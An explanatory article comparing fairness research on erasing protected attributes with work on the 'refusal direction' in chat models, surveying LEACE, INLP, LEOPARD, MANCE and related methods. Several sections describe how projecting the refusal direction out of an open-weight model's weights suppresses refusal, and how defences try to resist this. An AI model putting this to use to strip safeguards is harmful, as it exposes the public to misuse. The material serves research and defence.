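# What research on removing protected attributes predicts about erasing and protecting refusal in language models

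## Two kinds of erasure: protected attributes and refusal

Concept erasure means changing the numbers inside a machine-learning model so that nobody can predict a chosen property from them. Fairness researchers developed it to keep automated decisions from relying on protected attributes, such as gender or race, which a fair system should not use or reveal. Since 2024, people have also applied the same arithmetic to chat models, where a small edit can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The two lines of work share their tools and much of their mathematics but differ in who does the erasing, so a conclusion from fairness research may fail, or even reverse, when applied to refusal.

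### Representations, directions and projection

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers that researchers call a representation or an activation. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so we can measure the distance between two inputs or the direction from one group of inputs to another.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

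x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, processes each token separately. Both steps add to x rather than replacing it, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

To find out whether a representation carries a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the representation. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a threshold. A cruder tool needs no training at all: average the representations of one class, average those of the other, and subtract. The result is the mean-difference direction. Dividing it by its own length gives a unit vector r, and removing r from a representation x takes one line:

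x' = x − (x·r)r

The dot product x·r measures how far x extends along r. Subtracting that multiple of r from x removes the part of x along r and leaves the part at right angles to r unchanged. In two dimensions, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so x' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), and x'·r is zero. Applying this projection to every member of both classes makes the two class averages equal, because they differed only by a multiple of r. A linear edit is any change that projects one or more directions out of a model's representations in this way, or out of its weights, which has the same effect.

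Even when two classes have equal averages, a nonlinear classifier may still tell them apart. Suppose one class sits in a tight ball and the other in a wide shell around the same centre. No straight cut separates them well, but a classifier that measures distance from the centre does so easily. The field therefore has two standards. *LEACE* (2023), a paper that derives an exact formula for linear erasure, uses linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of the property does better than a constant guess under any convex loss (the bowl-shaped penalties for error that most classifiers train on). Full independence is stricter and requires that no predictor of any kind can learn the property from the representation.

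### What fairness researchers want to remove

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, motivate research on fair representations with two cases. Amazon's experimental hiring software reportedly penalised résumés containing terms like "women's". COMPAS, a tool that nine US states have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly marked black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Deleting the sensitive column from the data does not fix this, because other columns can reveal it, as ZIP code does when it correlates with ethnicity.

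Fair representation learning tries to remove an attribute and its proxies while keeping everything else. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) set the pattern. Its method gives each person a probability of belonging to each of a fixed number of prototypes, then replaces the original data with those probabilities. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties. The first grows when members of the protected group are assigned to any prototype more or less often than everyone else, the second when the prototypes reconstruct the original data poorly, and the third when they predict the outcome of interest poorly. These penalties conflict, so whoever sets the weights decides how much accuracy to give up for how much concealment.

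Zemel and colleagues had in mind an impartial party that builds the representation and a vendor that then trains a classifier on it for its own ends. Training one fair classifier would be simpler, but Cerrato and colleagues consider this separation the one advantage still unique to learning fair representations. The separation also leads to the usual test, which is to train new classifiers on the cleaned data and see whether they predict the attribute better than chance.

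That test is only as good as its classifiers. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) describes a vendor who tries to discriminate, and warns that a data owner who prepares for too weak an opponent will underestimate the unfairness. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) adds that downstream users with more powerful models than the eraser's may recover the attribute, and researchers have repeatedly done so.

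### What refusal training installs

Developers turn a text predictor into a chat model by training it further on human demonstrations and ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that annotators rate positively. Refusal is one behaviour this training produces, and the model may still be able to write what it declines to write. Removing that ability is a different technique, called unlearning.

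Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model that does not reason in text first must decide whether to refuse before it produces the first token of its answer. They also found that the long chain of thought a reasoning model writes before answering causally influences whether it refuses. Some developers are also moving away from all-or-nothing refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training based on the safety of the output, rather than on the apparent intent of the request as in older training, and this leaves room for partial answers. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to measure the safety of a model trained this way.

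Removable refusal matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who propose a defence against linear edits called *INSEP*, note that a company hosting its own model can filter inputs, monitor use and revoke access. Once the weights are public, the developer has none of these controls over other people's copies. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that the models' use is harder to monitor. They add that release is irreversible, because a hosting site can take a model down but cannot recall the copies. In February 2026 they put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the problem also affects capable systems.

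### Who erases and who recovers

In the fairness setting, the defender is a regulator or data owner who removes gender from a representation, and the attacker tries to recover it. With refusal, the attacker does the erasing, using access to the model's weights to project out the refusal direction. This is the mean-difference direction between harmful and harmless requests. Removing it suppresses refusal, which the defender wants to preserve.

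If a strong classifier can still find gender in the cleaned data, the fairness defender has failed, whereas a refusal defender can use any remaining information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones after the edit. But a fairness attacker only needs to predict an attribute, while a refusal defender needs to change how the model behaves, and a detectable trace of harm does not by itself make a model refuse.

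In both settings, the defender commits first. A data owner releases a representation before the vendor picks a classifier, and a developer releases weights before an adaptive attacker studies the defended model and chooses an attack. Brugere and colleagues assume this order in their threat model, in which the defender trains the model once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. This order limits what repair can achieve. A method that restores refusal after an edit could help someone who hosts an edited model and wants it safe, but the defender cannot apply it to a copy on the attacker's own machine.

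A defender of refusal also cannot simply reuse fairness methods. Brugere and colleagues observe that ordinary concept erasure would delete the refusal along with the signal. Their method trains the model to blur the difference that an attacker would measure, with extra training terms to preserve the refusals. This partly resembles the fairness setting, where a defender hides a signal and an attacker searches for it.

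### Harmful requests and refused requests

Harmfulness is a property of the request, while refusal is a behaviour of the model. The two coincide on everyday examples, since chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues computed their direction by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, contrasted requests that the model refuses with requests that it answers. Both call the result the refusal direction. When the labels agree on almost every example, an average cannot show whether the direction tracks harmfulness or refusal.

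Harmfulness and refusal can be told apart in cases where they don't match, which are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses (over-refusal). *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, collected both. Representations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, but by whether the model went on to refuse at the formatting tokens that close the prompt. At those later tokens, harmful requests the model accepted sat among the harmless ones it accepted. The paper also compared the refusal direction with a mean-difference direction for harmfulness, taken at the last instruction token. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two.

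The researchers therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the researchers' summary objected that "No" is still an answer, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal. The researchers largely agreed, and suggested that the direction drives the output of refusal words more than it drives declining in general. This narrows the meaning of "refusal direction" but does not change the finding that the two directions have different effects.

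Harmfulness is less clear-cut than a label suggests. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national responses to biological threats. An answer could serve education and defence, or it could inform an attacker. In experiments, "harmful" usually means that a request came from a dataset someone compiled as harmful. Harmfulness information is whatever in a model's representation of a request indicates that the request is harmful in this sense, whether or not the model refuses it.

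### Decoding, acting and restoring

After an edit, researchers can test whether a probe can still decode the property, whether the model still acts on it, and how easily someone can restore the behaviour. The result of one test may not predict the results of the others.

To test whether information can still be decoded after erasure, researchers train new probes on the edited representations and compare them with a constant guess. A probe that succeeds on fresh examples shows that the information is still there, but a failure doesn't show that it is gone, because the probe may have been too weak.

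A reader is the part of a model, or an outside classifier, that turns a representation into an output. A model can act on information only if some reader uses it. *LEACE* treats information about a concept in the hidden states as necessary for a model to use that concept, but it is not sufficient. In BERT, an older language model, linear probes identify parts of speech best from the earlier layers. But when the paper erased part-of-speech information one layer at a time, the model's predictions suffered most at layer 11, showing that the model depended on that information most there.

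Reblitz-Richardson reports a similar gap for refusal in OLMo-3, an open-weight model. Removing the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero, while a probe for moral content stayed at 100% accuracy and the model's score on moral judgement changed by only 0.02. The starting refusal rate was low, and moral content is broader than harmfulness, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the distinction than as a measurement of it.

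The effort needed to restore a behaviour is measured in its own units, such as training updates, examples or computing time. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, study an attacker who retrains a model to bring back an ability that its developer had removed. They construct a case in which the released representation holds no information about the target, yet a single training update recovers it. Measuring the information that remains in a model therefore cannot, on its own, establish a minimum effort for recovery.

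Researchers have drawn three conclusions about refusal from these kinds of evidence. One is that a linear edit is enough to remove refusal, based on Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction mediates it in 13 open chat models. Another is that the edit breaks the link between harmfulness information and refusal but leaves the information intact, so a suitable component that reads this information can restore refusal. Brugere and colleagues argue that a developer can train a model before release so that refusal depends on structure that linear edits do not affect.

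## What fairness researchers recovered after erasure

### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

The earliest of these experiments used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the contexts where it appears. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, and the vectors also reflect stereotypes in the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that an embedding trained on Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

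Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, describe the method that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed. It scores the gender bias of a word w as

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

with every vector scaled to length one. Words on the male side score above zero and words on the female side below it. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of gendered words, subtracted one member of each pair from the other, and found the main direction along which the ten differences lay. They projected this direction out of every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". They also made each neutral word equally close to both members of dozens of gendered pairs. By its own measure the method succeeded completely, because no neutral word had any projection left on the gender direction.

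Gonen and Goldberg labeled each word by its original bias and tested whether the edited vectors still revealed that label. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and split them into two groups with k-means, which clusters points by distance without using labels. The groups matched the original labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a classifier that can learn nonlinear boundaries. After training on 1,000 strongly biased words, it classified 88.88% of another 4,000 correctly, compared with 98.25% using the unedited vectors.

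In 2018, Zhao and colleagues proposed a rival method that trained new embeddings to concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users could then drop. It did about as badly. Clustering matched 85.6% of the labels, and the SVM was 96.53% accurate.

After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction barely changes the distances between neutral words, so words that shared a stereotype stay together. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

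These tests used the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the accuracies probably overstate how much a classifier could learn about an ordinary word. But recovery did not require a nonlinear method. The boundary between two k-means clusters is linear, so the "debiased" vectors failed even the weaker standard of resisting linear recovery.

### Training against an adversary

A different approach trains the model itself to hide the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested it on tweets. An encoder turns each tweet into a vector, a task classifier predicts something useful from that vector, and an adversary, which is a second classifier, predicts the author's race, gender or age from it. The adversary's training minimises its own error. The encoder and task classifier train to minimise

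(task error) − (adversary's error)

so the encoder improves by making the task easier and the adversary's job harder. In all the setups the adversary ended up near 50%, which was chance because the researchers had balanced the classes. Anyone watching only this number would have concluded that the attribute was gone.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the adversary's architecture and training data. Their two tasks were predicting a tweet's sentiment and predicting whether it mentioned another user. The race labels recorded dialect, African-American or Standard American English, which the researchers used as a proxy for race.

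| Task | Attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race and gender. For race in the sentiment task, it cut the new classifier's margin over chance by more than half, but for gender it cut a ten-point margin by less than two points. Recovery of race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

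Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting, where the encoder removes the attribute from its training examples but not from others, by attacking the training data itself. New classifiers still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy. They found some evidence that rare words were part of the problem, since these words get few updates during training and can keep their association with one group. Another, more general reason is probably that the adversary and the encoder change together, so a score near chance shows only that this adversary failed to keep up with this encoder. A new classifier has a much easier task because it trains against a frozen encoder.

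Stronger adversaries helped, but not reliably. Using five adversaries at once reduced recovery of race to 54.8% in the sentiment task, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. In a more realistic dataset, where race and sentiment were correlated, a new classifier recovered race at 73.5% without an adversary and at 60.6% with one. Enlarging the adversary in that dataset raised recovery to as much as 69.4%. Elazar and Goldberg advised others never to trust the adversary's own score and to check with a separately trained attacker, and later work on erasure has mostly followed that advice.

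### Iterative nullspace projection

In 2020 Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, in *Null It Out*, combined the two ideas. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), removes directions by projection, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done, but learns from data which directions to remove. For a binary attribute it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. The classifier amounts to a single vector w.
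2. Project w out of every representation. This moves the data onto the nullspace of w, the set of points whose dot product with w is zero, so this classifier now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the projected data. It usually still beats chance, because other directions carry part of the same information. Project again.
4. Stop when a new linear classifier does no better than always guessing the larger class.

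Each direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so the projections combine into one matrix that can be applied to new data. Each round removes one dimension.

The researchers tested INLP on GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, with 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear SVM separated the male-biased and female-biased words perfectly before erasure, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Learning the directions worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%. Clustering, which had revealed the gender bias that remained after the 2016 method, no longer separated the two groups either.

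The researchers trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer on vectors that had been through iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and it still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They said this was expected because INLP targets only linear classifiers.

The 2020 INLP paper also reported that after erasure, an RBF-kernel SVM, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, predicted gender no better than chance. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, later ran the same kind of test on the same data and got 94.42% accuracy. Differences in the classifier's settings or the number of INLP rounds could explain the gap. Anyone relying on the 2020 result alone would have thought that INLP protected gender against this type of classifier.

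Erasure by INLP is still useful when the only classifier using the representation is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues also applied it to about 393,000 online biographies, using BERT representations to predict each person's occupation. An occupation classifier is unfair, by one common definition, if it recognises surgeons, for example, more reliably when they are men. INLP roughly halved the average size of this gap between men and women, from 0.184 to 0.095, while occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The occupation classifier was linear, so it could not use any nonlinear trace of gender that remained.

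The researchers point out that even the linear protection holds only on average over a dataset, so a linear classifier can fail to recover gender across all the biographies but still recover it among the nurses alone. They reduced this problem by training each round's classifier on the members of one randomly chosen occupation.

### One projection instead of many

INLP needs many rounds partly because an SVM maximizes the gap between two classes, which depends only on the points near the border. Projecting out the resulting direction can leave most of the two classes separated. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaces the SVM direction with the difference between the class means, which Arditi and colleagues later used for refusal. A single projection reduced the accuracy of linear gender classification in GloVe to 50.6%,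 while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. A theorem behind *LEACE* explains why equal class means are enough to prevent linear classifiers from recovering the attribute.

The MLP still predicted gender with 81.6% accuracy after the single projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP. The difference is small and may be noise. But if the other 34 projections had removed subtler traces of gender, the MLP should have been less accurate after INLP, and it was slightly more accurate.

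Haghighatkhah and colleagues also explained why the similarity between word vectors agreed better with human judgements after INLP, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions, not from removing gender. When the researchers followed their own single projection with 34 random ones, the correlation rose to an average of 0.478. Their method alone left the rest of the space much closer to its original state, changing 8 of 120 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, compared with 43 for INLP.

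A few outliers can pull an average away from most of the class. The researchers proposed a more robust version based on a multidimensional median and proved that it is close to the best possible in the worst case, but it is too slow to compute in hundreds of dimensions.

### Erasers aimed at nonlinear classifiers

By 2022 it was clear that an MLP could still predict gender after linear erasure, and researchers started to build erasers against nonlinear classifiers. *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (2022), by some of the researchers behind INLP, was an early attempt that used kernels. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two points that equals a dot product in some larger space, where a curved boundary from the original space can become flat. The paper applied a linear eraser in that larger space. The eraser searches for the subspace whose removal makes the best remaining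 linear classifier as weak as possible, and using a kernel extends this to a family of nonlinear classifiers.

Iskander and colleagues note that kernel erasure does not protect against other types of nonlinear classifier, or even against the same kernel with different parameters. In their test on GloVe, an RBF-kernel SVM recovered gender with 96.2% accuracy after kernel erasure, which did no better than INLP at preventing recovery.

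Iskander and colleagues took another route, which they call iterative gradient-based projection. Each round trains a small neural network to predict the attribute. The network gives each representation x a score f(x), which is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the boundary between them. The method then moves x towards that boundary:

x' = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Here ∇f(x), the gradient, is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If f is linear, the step lands exactly on the boundary and the formula reduces to the projection in INLP. The networks in this method are linear within small regions, so the step lands where the boundary would be if the linear function around x applied everywhere. A new network then trains on the moved points, and the process repeats.

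On GloVe embeddings, gradient-based projection reduced an RBF-kernel SVM's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 69.89%, still about 20 points above chance. This was a fairly demanding test because the eraser had trained against neural networks, not SVMs. Earlier methods did much worse against classifiers outside the eraser's own family. On tweets, gradient-based projection reduced a two-layer MLP's accuracy at predicting race from 75.67% to 56.53%.

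*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) removes gender information by deleting whole components of a model's final representations, because editing the text removes too little. The language model RoBERTa predicted gender from a biography with 99% accuracy, and still reached about 90% after the researchers replaced first names with "Sam" and neutralised the gendered words. TaCo splits the representations into 20 components, estimates how much each one contributes to predicting gender and to predicting occupation, deletes those that matter most for gender relative to occupation, and trains a new occupation classifier on the rest.

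Jourdan and colleagues tested TaCo on biographies with four language models, using logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a two-layer MLP. In their plots, the MLP recovered less gender information after TaCo than after INLP or LEACE, with a similar loss of occupation accuracy. They also claim that no model could recover what TaCo removes. This is true of the deleted components, but it doesn't establish that gender is unrecoverable, because the remaining components may also carry it. They acknowledge in their limitations section that some components mix information about gender and occupation. Tests with two types of classifier are also weak evidence for a claim about all types.

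*LEOPARD* comes closer to aiming at full independence. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a projection after which the two classes have the same distribution, and not merely the same average. They measure the difference between the classes with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. If x and x' are random members of one class, y and y' random members of the other, and k is a kernel, its square is

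MMD² = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for an average. The first two terms measure how similar members of a class are to each other, and the last how similar they are to members of the other class. With the kernel that LEOPARD uses, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case no classifier could tell the classes apart. In practice the method estimates this quantity from samples and only makes it small. It works better after an initial pass of *LEACE*, which takes care of the linear part.

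After LEOPARD with that initial pass, an MLP recovered gender from GloVe with 51.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%. This is one of the clearest cases of nonlinear recovery falling close to chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger also reran two earlier erasers, FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each class. Accuracy after these was 52.7% and 53.7%, respectively. The older methods did better on tweets, where an MLP recovered race with 53.7% accuracy after either of them and about 57% after LEOPARD, down from 88%. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest that LEOPARD is limited when an attribute has a strongly nonlinear encoding, because a projection can only delete dimensions.

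The broadest test so far is in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026), which starts from the idea that real representations fill only a thin, curved region of the available space, and that an edit does less damage if it stays within that region. Like gradient-based projection, MANCE trains a neural network to find the attribute and moves each representation against the gradient. But before each step, it finds the directions in which the nearest unedited representations vary, and keeps only the part of the step along those directions. It also limits the step to a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies *LEACE* and then removes the two directions in which the spread of the two classes differs most.

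The researchers erased three concepts from 13 language models: gender in biographies, sycophancy, and whether a response is unsafe. The third is the closest concept in this literature to harmfulness information. They then trained a new MLP on the edited representations. The figures below are averages over the 13 models, for edits that lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points on a related property the researchers wanted to keep.

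| Concept | MLP accuracy after LEACE | MLP accuracy after MANCE++ | Always guessing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.3% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Sycophancy | 69.3% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Unsafe response | 73.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

MANCE++ reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to within half a point of chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, did so in none. Taken at face value, this is full nonlinear erasure with almost no other loss.

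There are reasons to be cautious about this result. MANCE produces a series of edited versions, and Avitan and colleagues report the one from which the MLP recovered least on the test data, which favours the method. The MLP used to check the erasure is also weaker than the one used to perform it, with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps, compared with 512 units and 800 steps. Many of the final accuracies equal the share of the larger class to three decimal places, which is the score of a classifier that always guesses that class. That could mean that nothing is left to find, or that this MLP was too small or too briefly trained to find it. The researchers describe their results as measurements with a fixed classifier, not as guarantees.

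### How close recovery fell to chance, and at what cost

Two groups have run the same test on several of these methods, training an MLP to recover gender from BERT's representations of the biographies. Each group trained its own classifiers, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Eraser | Tested by | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Iskander and colleagues | 99.3% | 79.9% |
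| Kernel erasure | Iskander and colleagues | 97.4% | 78.2% |
| INLP | Iskander and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.7% |
| Gradient-based projection | Iskander and colleagues | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| KRaM | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Chance accuracy is 53.5% for gender and 33.5% for occupation. INLP and kernel erasure left gender almost fully readable. LEOPARD brought gender accuracy within a percentage point of chance, but in doing so removed more than half of the occupation classifier's margin over chance.

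Across these studies, an eraser usually defeats the classifiers it was built against, but other classifiers can usually recover the attribute. The other classifier may be an MLP when the eraser targeted linear classifiers, one with a different kernel when it targeted a single kernel, or a fresh copy of the adversary from training. This pattern is very consistent for linear erasers. Avitan and colleagues also found it in modern language models, where a new MLP beat chance by an average of 14 to 19 points after INLP or *LEACE*.

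The exceptions are all recent methods that target nonlinear classifiers: LEOPARD, FaRM and KRaM on GloVe, LEOPARD on the biographies, and MANCE++ on most of the language models it was tested on. They show that erasure can reduce nonlinear recovery to near chance in practice, which readers of the work up to 2022 might have doubted. But these studies tested recovery with MLPs of modest size, and none used a classifier designed for the particular eraser. Given what happened with the RBF-kernel SVM and INLP, it would be unwise to treat these results as proof that the attribute is gone.

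Some of the remaining signal also cannot be removed without losing useful information. Jourdan and colleagues calculate that occupation alone is enough to guess gender with 62% accuracy in the biographies, because so many occupations are mostly male or mostly female. A representation that revealed everyone's occupation perfectly would therefore reveal gender at least that well. This makes the MANCE++ result for gender rather surprising, since accuracy on occupation fell by only 1.4 points on average while accuracy on gender fell to chance. Both results could still hold, because the occupation classifier makes mistakes, and those mistakes could happen to hide gender. A natural test would be to predict occupation first and then guess gender from that prediction.

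## What linear erasure guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

A single projection stopped linear classifiers from finding gender in word vectors, yet a small neural network still found it more than 80% of the time. A theorem in *LEACE* explains the first result and leaves room for the second. It is easiest to follow in a toy model whose representations have only two coordinates, with four equally likely requests:

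| Request | Representation | After removing the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Harmless | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Harmful | (4, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Harmful | (4, 3) | (0, 3) |

The harmless requests average (0, 0) and the harmful ones average (4, 0), so the mean difference is (4, 0). Projecting it out sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so both classes then average (0, 0).

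### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* proves that three conditions on a representation x and a class label y are equivalent:

- x linearly guards y, so no linear predictor of y beats the best constant guess under any convex loss.
- Every class has the same average representation.
- Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with y.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If the label y is 0 or 1 and a share p of examples is in class 1, the covariance between x and y is p(1 − p) times the mean difference. EleutherAI, a research lab that worked on LEACE, links covariance to the mean difference in a blog post. In the toy model the covariance is ¼ × (4, 0) = (1, 0) before the edit and (0, 0) after it.

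The proof that equal averages suffice rests on Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is never less than the function's value at the average. Take any linear predictor b + w·x, and let m be the average representation of class y. Then

average loss on class y ≥ loss at the average prediction = L(b + w·m, y)

The equality holds because averaging a linear function's predictions gives the same number as applying the function to the average input. If every class has the same average m, the right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs b + w·m for every input. So for any linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

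Logistic regression fitted to the edited points gives the second coordinate a weight of zero and predicts 50% for every point, for an average log loss of 0.693. A weight of 1 improves the predictions for (0, 3) and (0, −1) but worsens those for (0, −3) and (0, 1) by more, raising the loss to 1.181. A weight of −1 gives the same loss.

The converse follows from the slope of the logistic regression loss at the best constant prediction, where all weights are zero. The slope for each weight is minus the covariance between that coordinate of x and y. Before the edit, this slope was −1 for the first coordinate, so increasing that weight would have reduced the loss. A constant prediction can be optimal only if every slope is zero, which means zero covariance and equal averages.

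The projection that Arditi and colleagues used on refusal removes a difference in mean activations, so an attacker can rely on it to defeat fitted linear probes for harmfulness on the activations used to compute those means. However, the theorem does not imply that the model will stop refusing.

### The smallest edit that works

Many edits make the class averages equal, including replacing every representation with zeros. LEACE is the one that moves the data least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that combine a linear map with a constant shift. Its formula is

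r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the data. The formula works in three steps:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by W. This is whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance one and no two directions are correlated.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the part of the whitened data that is correlated with the label.
3. Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening, and subtract the result from x.

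In the toy model, μ is (2, 0) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 5, so whitening divides the first by 2 and the second by √5. For the harmful point (4, 3), subtracting μ gives (2, 3) and whitening gives (1, 1.34). The part correlated with the label is (1, 0), which unwhitens to (2, 0). Subtracting this from the original point gives (2, 3). The same steps move the harmless point (0, 1) to (2, 1). LEACE sets every point's first coordinate to 2, and plain projection sets it to 0, so the two results differ only by a constant shift.

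When coordinates are correlated, whitening can reduce how far erasure moves the points. *LEACE* gives an example in which the first coordinate, a, and the label are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. All the information about the label is in the second coordinate. Plain projection and LEACE hide the label equally well, but projection deletes the second coordinate, which moves the points by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces it with a, the part that the first coordinate can predict, which moves them by an average squared distance of 1.

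With two classes, LEACE removes at most one dimension. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance.

An attacker can defeat linear probes for harmfulness with a very small edit. But even an edit that is small on average could damage an ability that depends on the deleted dimension.

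### What fitted linear classifiers miss

After the edit, the second coordinate has an absolute value of 1 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, so a threshold of 2 on the absolute value separates the classes perfectly.

Even a linear rule can do better than chance. Calling a request harmful when its second coordinate is above 2 classifies every point correctly except (0, −3), which is three out of four. The theorem allows this because it covers convex losses, and accuracy is not one. A convex loss penalises a mistake more heavily the further the point is on the wrong side of the threshold, and (0, −3) is 5 units too low. Logistic regression with this threshold and a weight of 1 has a loss of 1.42, about twice that of a constant guess. Ordinary training would therefore not find this rule, but someone choosing thresholds by accuracy would.

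The guarantee has the same gap for ranking. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance level. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal class averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score. They do guarantee it for a logistic regression fitted to optimality on the same data, because it outputs the same value for every example.

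*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a related problem with approximate erasure. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability just over one half has almost the same log loss as guessing, yet its accuracy is 100%. Erasure that leaves a classifier only a tiny advantage in log loss over guessing can therefore still let it recover the attribute perfectly.

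Their alternative defines guardedness by accuracy. If the classes are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, then how often a two-way linear classifier gives each output can differ between the classes by at most 4ε, summed over both outputs. The toy model reaches this limit. Its best linear classifier beats chance by 0.25, and the threshold at 2 flags half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, a difference of 0.5 for each output and 1 in total.

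After a successful linear edit, an attacker who runs logistic regression on the fitted activations can expect to find nothing, but may still be able to pick out some harmful requests with a single well-chosen threshold.

### Stacked classifiers

A language model's output layer might still recover a linearly erased attribute. Earlier work assumed it could not, because the layer is linear, but Ravfogel and colleagues found a flaw in this argument. The layer computes one linear score per class. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and the model usually picks a class with a high probability. Comparing scores in this way is nonlinear.

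Three classes are enough to show the effect in the toy model. Their scores are −x₂, 2 and x₂, where x₂ is the second coordinate. The first class wins at (0, −3), the second at (0, −1) and (0, 1), and the third at (0, 3). A second classifier that takes only the winning class as input can label the first and third "harmful" and the second "harmless", and it will always be right. Both classifiers are linear in their inputs.

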